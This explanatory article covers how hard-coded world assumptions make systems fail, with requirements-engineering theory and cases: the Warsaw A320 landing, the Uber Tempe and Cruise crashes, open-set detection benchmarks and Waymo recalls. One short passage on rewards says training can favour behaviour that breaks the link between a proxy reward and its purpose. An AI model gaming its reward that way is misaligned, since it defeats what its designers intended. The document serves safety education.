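# Hard-coded world assumptions as a source of AI failure

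## What a world assumption is and how it makes a system fail

A world assumption is a premise about how the environment behaves that must be true for a system to do its job. A thermostat relies on the air around its sensor being about as warm as the rest of the room, and a password prompt relies on people keeping their passwords secret. The assumption is hard-coded when designers fix it before the system goes into operation, whether in code, a list of labels, a reward function, an interface or a setting, and the running system cannot revise it. Designers cannot avoid making such assumptions, and most of them hold most of the time. When one does not hold, the system can fail even though it is working exactly as designed.

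AI systems depend on many assumptions of this kind, but the problem is older than machine learning. Logicians working on AI had run into it by 1969, and in the 1990s it was defined precisely by researchers in requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with working out what a system is for.

### Requirement, specification and domain

The standard account comes from Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, two software researchers who published "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" in 1997. It separates three kinds of statement, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary based on the paper, defines by grammatical mood. A requirement is a wish that describes the environment as the customer would like the machine to make it. A domain assumption is a statement of fact about how the environment is with or without the machine. A specification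 is also a wish, but one that a programmer can implement directly. Jackson, in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, further restricts a specification to mentioning only things that the machine and its environment share, such as a key press or a signal to a motor, and to constraining only those that the machine controls.

A locked door shows why the requirement, the specification and the world assumptions are all necessary. The requirement is that only authorised people get in. A keypad can detect only keystrokes, so the designer specifies that the door unlocks when someone enters a valid password. To connect this specification to the requirement, the designer assumes that authorised people have a password, remember it and do not share it. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, points out that the same lock might work well in an office but fail entirely in a care home, where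 residents who cannot remember their passwords share them with one another.

Zave and Jackson's relation puts this in one line:

D, S ⊨ R

Here D stands for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The symbol ⊨ means "entails", so R is true in every situation where D is true and the machine meets S. Chopra (2012), in *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation*, instead writes K, S ⊢ R, with K for the domain assumptions. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde calls this a satisfaction argument and adds the condition that the premises must be consistent with each other. Otherwise a designer could "prove" any requirement, because contradictory premises entail everything.

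Van Lamsweerde also divides the statements in D into three kinds. Some follow from natural law and will not change. Others are hypotheses that usually hold, such as that nobody uses a handbrake below −50 °C. The rest are expectations about what people and other equipment will do. The last two kinds are the risky ones because they can be true when the system is designed and false a year later.

Whether a statement is an assumption also depends on who is responsible for making it true, so calling it one is partly a decision to leave it to somebody else. *Deriving Specifications of Dependable Systems* (Mazzara, 2010) takes the sentence "trains are supposed to stop at red signals" from a railway case study. For a team writing control software for an existing line, this is an assumption about the environment, but a team designing the whole railway has to make it true.

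### Three faults behind one failure

The relation is conditional, so any assurance based on it applies only where D is true. When R fails, there are three possible causes.

Van Lamsweerde's running example is an automatic car handbrake. The requirement is that the brake releases when the driver wants to set off. The machine cannot detect what the driver wants, so under the specification it releases the brake when a sensor reports that the engine speed has risen. The specification relies on three assumptions to meet the requirement: the sensor is accurate, the engine speeds up only when someone presses the accelerator, and drivers press the accelerator only when they want to set off.

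Suppose a programmer reverses a comparison, so the brake releases when the engine slows. S is then built wrongly, and enough tests against the specification will find the error. Now suppose the code is right, but drivers needed a brake that holds on a slope until the engine can pull the car. R is then wrong, and the fix is to ask drivers again what they need. In the third case, which van Lamsweerde works out, S works as specified but D is false. Starting the air conditioning also raises the engine speed, so on a hot day the brake can release with nobody's foot on the pedal.

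Easterbrook connects these cases to the old engineering distinction between verification and validation. Verification checks that the program meets the specification S, and that S together with the domain assumptions D yields the requirements R. In principle, a computer could do both checks. Validation checks whether R and D match the real world, which always takes human judgement. A test suite derived from the specification relies on the same assumptions about the world, so every test can pass even when D is false.

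The three faults are harder to separate in practice than in theory. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) applies the relation to machine learning and treats each failure as evidence of incomplete domain assumptions, poorly stated requirements, or a specification that does not carry out the requirements. It also allows three repairs: change S, refine R, or redraw D to state where the system can be relied on. All three may be possible for the same failure. The handbrake's makers could fit a release button, adopt a weaker requirement, or tell drivers to leave the air conditioning off until they are moving. Which of these counts as correcting the fault depends on cost and on who can be expected to comply.

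### The Warsaw landing of 1993

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt ran off the end of the runway at Warsaw, struck an embankment and caught fire. Two of the 70 people on board died. Jackson made the accident a standard example of a false domain assumption.

An A320 has three main means of slowing down on the ground. Spoilers are panels that rise from the wings, destroy the remaining lift and so press the aircraft's weight onto its wheels. Reversers turn the engines' thrust forwards. Then there are the wheel brakes. Reverse thrust in flight is especially dangerous, and spoilers that destroy lift have no business opening fully just above a runway, so the designers locked both out until the aircraft was on the ground. No sensor detects "on the ground" as such. The designers used signs of it instead:

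- The spoilers needed either a load of at least 6,300 kg on the shock absorber of each main landing-gear leg, or wheels on both main legs turning faster than 72 knots.
- The reversers needed the load on both legs. Wheel speed did not count.
- The wheel brakes, in their primary mode, needed the wheels on both legs to reach 80% of a reference speed that the brake computer calculated.

The crew could not override the lock on the spoilers and reversers, so for the reversers, R was roughly "reverse thrust is available if and only if the aircraft is on the runway". S was "reverse thrust is available if and only if both shock absorbers carry the load". D, the premise that connects them, was "both shock absorbers carry the load if and only if the aircraft is on the runway". An aircraft in the air puts no such load on its legs, so D held in flight and protected against reverse thrust there. But D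 also assumed that an aircraft on the runway loads both legs, which was false at Warsaw for nine seconds.

A storm front was crossing the airport. Air traffic control had warned of windshear, a sudden change of wind, so the crew added about 20 knots to their approach speed. By touchdown the wind had shifted to an 18-knot tailwind, and the limit was 10. The pilot banked right to counter a crosswind, and the right landing gear leg touched first, 770 metres past the start of the runway. About four seconds later the crew had selected full reverse thrust, but it had no effect. The left leg took its load nine seconds after the first touch, at 1,525 metres, with about 1,275 metres of wet runway left. The spoilers rose and the reversers started to move only then, and the wheel brakes began to work about four seconds later. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots.

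The bank explains only part of the delay. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, reconstructed the forces from the official data and his own estimates of the aerodynamics. When the nose wheel came down at 149 knots, the wings were still carrying about 49.5 tonnes of an aircraft that weighed just under 59. That left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels, but the two shock absorbers needed 6.3 tonnes each to compress, or 12.6 in total. The lift was therefore keeping the spoilers locked, although their purpose is to remove it. Even with the wings level, enough weight would have taken about four seconds to settle on the wheels.

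The alternative sign, wheel speed, also failed to show that the aircraft was on the ground, because the left wheels were not on the runway and the right ones were aquaplaning, riding on a film of water without spinning up. Leyman attributes the aquaplaning to standing water and worn tyres combined with the light load. So the two signs of being on the ground failed for a common reason, even though they look like independent safeguards.

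Textbooks give a simpler account. In Easterbrook's version, reverse thrust is enabled if and only if the wheel sensors send pulses (S1), the sensors send pulses if and only if the wheels are turning (D1), and the wheels are turning if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway (D2). Together these imply the requirement that reverse thrust is enabled if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. Aquaplaning makes D2 false because the aircraft moves without its wheels turning, so the requirement fails. Van Lamsweerde gives the same premise, qualified with "might". The example illustrates the logic well, but it does not quite match the A320, whose reversers depended on load alone. Wheel rotation mattered for the spoilers and the brakes. This correction changes which premise was false, but the failure still has the form Jackson described.

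The official investigation named the crew's decisions as the cause and treated the design of the braking logic as something that affected their actions. Leyman's calculations suggest that changing either the false premise in that logic or the crew's decisions would have kept the aircraft on the runway, which was about 2,800 metres long. If the trigger had been one main leg plus the nose leg, as on the A330 and A340, and nothing else had changed, the aircraft would have stopped 2,745 metres from the start of the runway. If the crew had kept within the airline's own limits for speed and tailwind, and the wings had been level, both main legs would have taken their load promptly and the aircraft would have stopped at 2,225 metres. Leyman concludes that it is not useful to isolate a single cause.

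By his estimate, the logic worked only up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed, so it also assumed that pilots would stay within that limit. Airbus permitted an extra 15 knots in windshear, which left a margin of 8 knots. Lufthansa permitted 20, which reduced the margin to 3. The aircraft crossed the 50-foot mark about 29 knots too fast. Whether D held therefore depended partly on the crew, whose guide was the flight manual. In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin translated the manual's description of the braking systems into formal diagrams and found it ambiguous and incomplete.

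### Where AI met the problem first

AI researchers met the same difficulty when they tried to write D down in logic. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes wanted programs that could prove that a plan would work. In one of their examples, a person looks up a telephone number and then makes a call. The proof needs a premise that people would normally take for granted, that the person still has the telephone after looking up the number. With n actions and m properties of the world, a designer might have to write n × m statements about what each action leaves unchanged. This is called the frame problem. The natural solution is a default rule that nothing changes unless an axiom implies that it does. The rule is compact, but it is itself a world assumption, and it is false wherever other people are moving things around.

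The qualification problem, which McCarthy named later, is the difficulty of listing everything that must be true for an action to succeed. A rowing boat will take someone across a river only if it has oars, doesn't leak, isn't chained to the bank, and so on. No finite list of preconditions is complete, so nobody can write out D in full. Easterbrook gives an aircraft example in which mice stow away in the wheel compartment and use the wheels for exercise. An engineer has to judge which exceptions are likely and serious enough to handle, and assume the others won't happen.

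Under Raymond Reiter's closed-world assumption of 1978, a system takes a simple fact P to be false if its database does not entail P. This is sensible for an airline timetable, because if no direct flight between two cities is listed, there is none. But if nobody has entered a patient's allergy in a medical file, the same rule leads the system to conclude that the patient has no allergy, which could kill the patient. The rule is safe only where the record is complete, and that depends on the people who keep it. The rule can also lead to a logical contradiction. If a database contains only "A or B", it entails neither A nor B, so the system takes both to be false, which contradicts the database.

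### False assumptions and distribution shift

McCarthy, Hayes and Reiter wrote their premises down as axioms and rules. In a system that learns from data, many premises are never written down. Bennaceur and colleagues observe that such a system's behaviour depends implicitly on assumptions about its training data and its surroundings. Only some of the resulting failures are cases of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Distribution shift is written P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y), where x is the input and y the correct answer, and it can also occur without a failure of this kind.

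A car that brakes for pedestrians might use a learned detector and a fixed braking rule. If the car is moved to a town with twice as many children, the distribution shifts, but if the detector is just as good with children as with adults, every premise that the requirement depends on remains true and nothing goes wrong. A premise can also be false without any shift. If the designers gave the detector no category for people in wheelchairs, and wheelchair users were equally common in the training images and on the road, the premise that every person fits one of the available categories has been false from the first day. More images from the same streets will not help, because the annotators have no label for wheelchair users. A monitor that compares incoming images with the training set will not detect anything unusual.

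The overlap occurs where the premise is that conditions in use will resemble those in training. Most learned systems need some version of this premise, so it belongs in D, and a shift can make it false. For example, a detector trained in clear weather relies on pedestrians being visible, which may not hold in fog. Bennaceur and colleagues represent such variations as alternative domains D′ in which the same system no longer satisfies R, and search for them in a driving simulator. A shift can also falsify a premise that somebody wrote by hand, as when the password lock moves from the office to the care home. The move triggers the failure, and the fixed premise explains the form it takes. Retraining may help the detector handle fog, but it can't fix the lock, which has no learned part.

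### Where designers put their assumptions

In AI systems, designers insert premises at three main points, and learning does not automatically reach any of them.

The first is the perception ontology, the list of object and event types that a perception system can report. A detector may become more accurate for years without any change to its list. If something isn't on the list, the detector either mislabels it or doesn't report it at all. This fault contributed to the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

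The reward is the number that a learning system is trained to increase. Designers usually want something they cannot measure, so they use a measurable proxy, such as points in a game or a rating from a user. They assume that more of the proxy means more of what they want. The A320's braking logic relied on a similar premise about loaded shock absorbers, but it did nothing to bring about the conditions in which that premise failed. Training can bring such conditions about, because it favours any behaviour that raises the reward, including behaviour that breaks the link between the reward and its purpose.

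A language model works as an agent when it acts in steps, calling tools and reading their results. The software around the model, called the scaffold, runs this loop and sets the agent's tools, memory and permissions. The scaffold's developers decide in advance where files are, which actions are possible and what a tool's reply means. If the scaffold treats the absence of an error message as proof that a tool call succeeded, it applies the closed-world assumption to errors, and the model has only the tool's reply to reason from.

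## Perception systems with a fixed list of things and events

An automated car processes sensor data in several stages before deciding whether to brake, and each stage works only with what the previous one passes on. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the Tempe crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes these stages in Uber's test car in unusual detail. The car carried radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. When these sensors detected an object, the software tracked it, calculated its speed and heading, and classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other".

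The class then determined how the software predicted the object would move. For instance, the software generally gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It generated possible paths from the goal and the object's earlier positions, and if one of them crossed the car's own path, the car changed its plan or braked. A wrong label could therefore give an object the wrong goal and a predicted path that did not cross the car's, in which case the car would not slow down for it.

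### Why a classifier must pick something from its list

A closed-set classifier has to assign every input to one of the classes its designers gave it. It usually computes a score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Here z_i is the score for class i, and the sum runs over every class on the list. Suppose the classes are vehicle, pedestrian and bicycle, and an object's scores for them are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

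The three numbers add up to 1 whatever is in front of the camera. If the object is a sofa lying in the road, and it scores 2, 1 and 0, the output is still "vehicle, 67%". That figure is at best the probability that the object is a vehicle given that it is one of the three types. This condition is a world assumption, and the output does not show whether it holds.

Softmax also discards information that might have shown that none of the classes fitted. Only the differences between scores affect the result, so uniformly low scores of −8, −9 and −10 produce exactly the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. *LOC* (2025), a paper on mapping the space around a car, notes that closed-set models are often overconfident about unknown objects. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) describes most deployed detectors as closed-set, with fixed categories such as vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

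The obvious repair is to add a class for everything else. Uber's software had one, and it did not prevent the crash.

### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lighting. Uber's car, a modified Volvo XC90, was approaching at about 44 mph under the software's control, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed what the software made of the woman from the car's own records:

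| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
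| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

She was walking steadily from left to right across the lanes, a path that is not in the table. The sensors had recorded enough positions to show this, but whenever her label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Without that history, it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. If a vehicle or bicycle label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software combined that history with the goal for the label and predicted that she would travel along the lane.

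The "other" label did not help, because the software assigned such objects no goal. It treated them as stationary and did not consider them obstacles unless they were directly in the car's path. Even the "pedestrian" label would have helped only partly. The software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only near a crosswalk, although it could extrapolate a crossing from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. In one passage, the NTSB also attributes the failure to recognise the woman to the missing crosswalk. In its later, more precise analysis, the NTSB states that the software could identify pedestrians but could not assign them the goal of jaywalking.

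Because the history was lost, the software did not recognise an emergency until the car was too close to stop. At detection, 5.6 seconds before impact, a car travelling at 45 mph (20.1 m/s) would have been about 113 m away. (The NTSB's own estimate is about 350 feet, or 107 m.) Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², so the car needed about 29 m to stop (v²/2a, where v is speed and a is deceleration), and it had nearly four times that. When the software first recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car had about 24 m left, which was 5 m too little.

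That calculation understates the stopping distance, because Uber also capped the rate of increase in braking at 5 m/s³. At that rate the brakes take 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the car needs about 42 m to stop. The car came within that distance 2.1 seconds before impact, while the software was predicting that a bicycle would continue along the next lane.

The Volvo could brake harder than Uber's software allowed. Tempe police calculated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that stretch of road. If the brakes had responded instantly, the car would have stopped from 45 mph in about 22 m, just within the 24 m available. But the software did not brake for the next second. Whenever avoiding a collision required more than its limits allowed, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber had added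 the delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently when there was no need. The operator got no alert when the delay began.

When it ended, the car was less than 4 m from the woman. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash, the system was designed to sound an alert and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, killing her.

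The system had reported no faults during the trip. Its design depended on people crossing at crosswalks, objects keeping one label, unknown objects staying put and the operator watching the road. Uber had good reason to know that people crossed elsewhere. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and its training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for them. The company relied on the operator to deal with these pedestrians. On this trip the operator looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where a mobile phone lay, for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked back at the road about one second before impact.

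The NTSB determined that the probable cause was that the operator was distracted by the phone and failed to monitor the road and the system. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors, all consequences of an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were the impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The board expected a developmental system to have limitations, but criticized Uber for having too few safeguards for when those limitations mattered.

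The car already had one such safeguard, Volvo's own emergency braking, but it was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. It could avoid a collision without stopping the car within 24 m, because slowing the car gave the woman time to walk clear.

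After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed, allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and brake hard even if a crash was unavoidable. It also removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and prevented the collision. The simulation can't show which change prevented it, because the newer software also recognised the woman as a pedestrian from 88 m away. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

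### When the list contains events

Software can also sort events into fixed types and assign a response to each type. On 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) while trying to pull over. Cruise commissioned and published two investigations (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes.

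The pedestrian had entered a crosswalk against the signal, crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in the next one. A human-driven Nissan hit her there and threw her back in front of the Cruise car. The software had been tracking both her and the Nissan, and 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, its predicted paths for them were consistent with a collision. But Exponent found that it checked these paths only for conflict with the car's own route. It did not check whether two other road users might hit each other, so it had no basis to plan for what such a collision might throw into its lane.

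After the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the Cruise car's software tracked her only intermittently. It last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the car struck her. The car braked in response to a cruder signal, the detection of "occupied space" ahead, but too late to slow by more than 0.5 mph, from 19.1 to 18.6 mph, before impact. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, a safety analysis based on the two investigations, counts the reaction to an unidentified obstacle among the things that went right.

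Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that the car would have had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which was when she landed in its lane, and concluded that the collision might not have been avoidable. Koopman reads the same figure as showing that an immediate response would have avoided it. The software would have had to react with no delay after she landed, or to anticipate the danger from the collision in the next lane, and Koopman argues that it had the information to do so.

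The dragging is easier to explain. As Exponent describes the design in Cruise's filing, the software sorted the object in a collision into one of two groups: motor vehicles and other large objects, or vulnerable road users and other small objects. It classified the location of the impact as front, rear, left side or right side, using tracking data from just before the impact. At that moment the car's body hid most of the pedestrian from the lidar sensors the collision system relied on, and they could detect only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and inferred a side impact.

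A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, and the car would have stayed where it was. The side impact triggered an "outermost lane stop", a manoeuvre to get the car out of traffic. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop. The car moved off again less than a tenth of a second after stopping and reached 7.7 mph. Exponent thought an alert human driver would have noticed some sort of impact and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

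The car finally stopped because of another misreading. One wheel was spinning on the pedestrian's leg, at a different speed from the others. According to Luu's notes on Quinn Emanuel's report, the car's systems flagged this as a failed wheel-speed sensor. Without that false diagnosis, the car could have continued the manoeuvre for up to 100 feet.

This was a different fault from the one in Tempe. The correct answer, "front", was on the list. Exponent found that the software had classified the pedestrian only intermittently, but ruled this out as a cause of the dragging because the software treated every object that was not a vehicle as it would a pedestrian. Exponent also found no evidence of hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed. The harm occurred because the car's response depended on a single estimate of where she was, and that response was safe only if nobody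 was under the car. Koopman points out that the software had recently tracked a pedestrian, lost her and then registered a collision. He thinks the car should therefore not have moved again without at least the approval of Cruise's remote staff.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, located the defect in the collision detection subsystem of 950 driving systems. The company wrote that the fault could recur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could happen this way once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise changed the software and reported that the new version would have kept the car stationary on 2 October.

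NHTSA was also investigating how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians more generally, after two crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video for officials, but that connection problems probably disrupted playback in three meetings and that staff did not point out the dragging.

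### Letting the software answer "unknown"

The simplest technical remedy is a reject option, where the software reports an object as unknown if its highest class probability is below a threshold the designers set. With a threshold of 0.7, the software would report the object that scored 0.67 for "vehicle" as unknown. The method works only if unfamiliar objects get lower probabilities than familiar ones, and an overconfident classifier may give them higher probabilities instead.

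Researchers have therefore looked for better ways to detect unfamiliar inputs. *Energy-Based Open-Set Active Learning for Object Classification* (2026) traces this work from statistical models of how extreme a score is, through changes to the classifier's output, to networks that try to reconstruct the input and treat a poor reconstruction as a warning. An energy score, −log Σ_j e^(z_j), retains information about the overall level of the class scores z_j, which softmax discards. The energy is about −2.4 for an object with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and about 7.6 for one with scores of −8, −9 and −10. The higher energy marks the second object as less familiar, although softmax gives both objects the same class probabilities.

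In *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) tested such scores on real roads. They recorded 52 driving scenes in clear and cloudy weather, rain, snow and darkness, and labelled each lidar point as one of 19 known classes or as part of an unknown object. The unknown objects, which included ladders, shopping carts, office chairs and cardboard boxes, appeared only in the validation and test scenes, so the networks did not see them during training.

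To compare the scores, the researchers measured how often a randomly chosen unknown point received a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen known one. Guessing would achieve 50%. With a network called P3Former, the reject option based on the highest class probability achieved 26%, so the network was usually more confident about the unknown points than about the known ones. The energy score raised this only to 38%. A different score, which is high for points that fit none of the known classes, reached 90% with the same network but only 45% with another that combined lidar and cameras. No score was best for every network, so a developer cannot assume that a given score will work when added to an existing classifier.

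The best method overall, LIDO, which learns to recognise known classes and to score anomalies at the same time, reached 92%, but it made many errors when it had to decide which points were unknown. To catch 95% of the unknown points, it also wrongly flagged 32.66% of the known ones. A street has far more known points than unknown ones, so the false alarms far outnumber the correct detections. Yan and colleagues also set a threshold on separate validation scenes and applied it to the test scenes. Of all the test points that LIDO flagged or that were really unknown, only 1.07% were both, which means it falsely flagged or missed more than 90 points for every unknown point it correctly flagged.

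Flagging so much as unknown also worsened recognition of the known classes. LIDO's average overlap for these classes fell from 41% to 23% on the same scenes once it could answer "unknown". Better recognition of known classes did not guarantee better detection of unknown objects either. Adding cameras to one lidar network raised its score by more than 13 percentage points on ordinary scenes, but on the test scenes the version with cameras did worse than the one without, even on the known classes.

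Some of this error may matter less on the road than in the benchmark. These methods worked on single frames, whereas a car could ignore isolated points and wait for a detection to recur over several frames. But finding whole objects is also hard. In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) published what they believe was the first public dataset of road anomalies with dense 3D labels from lidar and cameras. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists a false-alarm rate of 37% for one baseline, an ensemble of networks, when catching 95% of anomalous points in STU's validation scenes. The same baseline found only 17.7% of the anomalous objects. The 37% and LIDO's 33% do not measure progress between 2025 and 2026, because the datasets differ and STU covers only clear daytime conditions.

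Another possible solution is a longer list of classes. Open-vocabulary detectors link images to language, so a user can ask for "mattress" or "ladder" without retraining the model, but someone still has to think of the word before the detector can look for the object. *DDStereo* (2026) observes that work on unknown objects in 3D has focused almost entirely on these detectors, and much less on open-set detection, which looks for anything absent from the training set. *LOC* argues that detecting unknown classes matters more for driving than naming things in detail, and that the emphasis on classification leads models to learn how known classes relate to one another instead of how to spot something new.

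Measuring the problem also depends on which objects annotators chose to label. If they have not marked a strange object in a test image, a detector that finds it gets no credit. *Beyond Known Objects* rechecked an existing dataset by hand and ended up with more than four times as many annotations of unknown objects as the dataset originally had. A related problem is bias in the labels, because annotators may think to include some people's wheelchairs, vehicles and clothing but not others'.

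### Estimating occupied space

A car can avoid an object without knowing what it is. Occupancy methods divide the space around the car into small cells and estimate which ones contain something. *Gaussian Based Adaptive Multi-Modal 3D Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2026) contrasts this with drawing a box around each object of a known class, and says that a grid can represent the shape of any physical structure, including an irregular hazard that has no defined class. Cruise's car braked in response to a signal of this general kind.

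Many occupancy systems still attach classes to the cells, and their developers report accuracy class by class. *ODG* (2025) set a record on Occ3D-nuScenes, a standard benchmark, with an average overlap of 35.54% between its predictions and the true cells of each class. Labelling a lorry's cells "bus" lowers this score, even though a car that braked for the lorry would be safe. The score therefore does not measure how often the system misses an obstacle, which a safety engineer would want to know.

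Occupancy models also have built-in assumptions. *OccAny* (2026) says that existing ones depend on labelled data from the places where they will operate and on precise knowledge of how the sensors are positioned on the car, and it presents a model designed to work without either. The model can use images from uncalibrated cameras in surroundings unlike its training data. It outperformed general-purpose models of 3D geometry, but was only competitive with self-supervised methods trained on the same kind of scene as the test.

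A grid of occupied cells also doesn't record where its contents are moving. In Tempe, Uber's software recorded the woman as outside the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact. A car that ignored labels and braked for anything in its lane would have started braking then, about 30 m away. Stopping at 7 m/s² would have taken 29 m even if the brakes had reached that rate instantly. To brake earlier, the car would have had to track the occupied space over time and predict its movement, whatever the label. Uber's cars already recorded the positions needed for that, and the company stopped discarding them after the crash.

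## Driving software that relies on maps and expected road conditions

A self-driving car can correctly detect and track every object around it and still drive somewhere it should not. Its planner, the software that chooses its path, also relies on assumptions about the road. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, gives its cars a detailed map, made in advance, of lanes, kerbs and signals. A planner that uses such a map finds a route through the mapped lanes, generates possible paths for the next few seconds and chooses among them. It depends on a current map, open lanes, working signals, a drivable surface and police officers who direct traffic in ways the software can follow.

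One common method is to give each path a cost and take the cheapest:

J(path) = Σ_k w_k c_k(path)

Each c_k measures something undesirable, such as hitting an object or blocking another vehicle, and the weight w_k sets how much it matters. Suppose a car is pulling over and a plastic bag lies where it would stop. Driving over the bag has a cost of 1 and stopping in the traffic lane has a cost of 5, so the car sensibly drives over the bag. If the software also assigns a cost of 1 to hitting a wooden pole, the car will drive into a pole in the same spot even though it has detected it. Waymo's recall filings give no such formula, but in several of the failures they describe, the car detected the hazard and then gave priority to something else.

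### Eight recalls in under three years

A manufacturer that decides its product has a safety defect must report the defect to NHTSA, the federal regulator that also investigated Cruise. Waymo owns the affected cars and updates their software itself, so it has often finished the repair before it files the report.

| Filed | Subject | Vehicles | Incidents reported | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2024 | Towed truck | 444 | 2 collisions | Software |
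| June 2024 | Utility pole | 672 | 1 collision | Software and map |
| May 2025 | Gates and chains | 1,212 | 16 collisions | Software |
| Dec 2025 | School buses | 3,067 | 12 citations | Software |
| May 2026 | Flooded roads | 3,791 | 1 event | Narrower operating conditions (interim) |
| June 2026 | Freeway work zones | 3,871 | At least 13 entries | Software, after a pause in freeway driving |
| Nov 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 entries | No freeway driving (interim) |
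| Nov 2026 | Police hand signals | 4,488 | 1 collision | Software |

A handful of incidents can lead to the recall of thousands of vehicles because cars that run the same software share its defects. In the oldest case, on 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) that the software may have wrongly predicted the motion of a towed vehicle that was not following behind the one pulling it.

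The filings are weaker evidence of how Waymo built the software. NHTSA's form has a field for the cause of the defect, but Waymo left it empty or entered "not reported" in all six recalls from February 2024 to June 2026. The only clues are in Waymo's descriptions of the defect and the sequence of events. For the towed truck, these descriptions do not show whether a programmer wrote the faulty prediction rule or a model learned it from data.

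### Poles, gates and chains

On 21 May 2024 an empty Waymo car was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision required four conditions at once:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system had given the pole a low "damage score".
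- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

The software relied on the map to mark an edge in front of any solid object whose damage score might be too low. Waymo finished changing both the software and the map within 16 days of the crash.

Safe Autonomy's *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a post on a blog about automated vehicle safety, calls the map change a workaround, because a car should avoid a pole wherever it stands. Its author speculates that each type of object has a setting for whether it is acceptable to hit, and that somebody set the one for utility poles wrongly. The filing mentions the score but does not state whether a person set it or a model learned it. The post also denies that there was any mapping error, but Waymo wrote that adding hard edges would make the map meet the company's own specifications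 near poles, which implies that the old map did not. Even if a model learned the score, the missing edge was an assumption fixed in advance.

Gates and chains can close a road that the map shows as open. NHTSA cited seven collisions between Waymo vehicles and such barriers from December 2022 to April 2024, and Waymo later reported nine more. None caused an injury. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes the collisions to how its software detected or responded to the barriers. This explanation doesn't establish whether the cars failed to detect the barriers or detected them and drove on, nor does it identify a coded rule or a learned behaviour as the cause.

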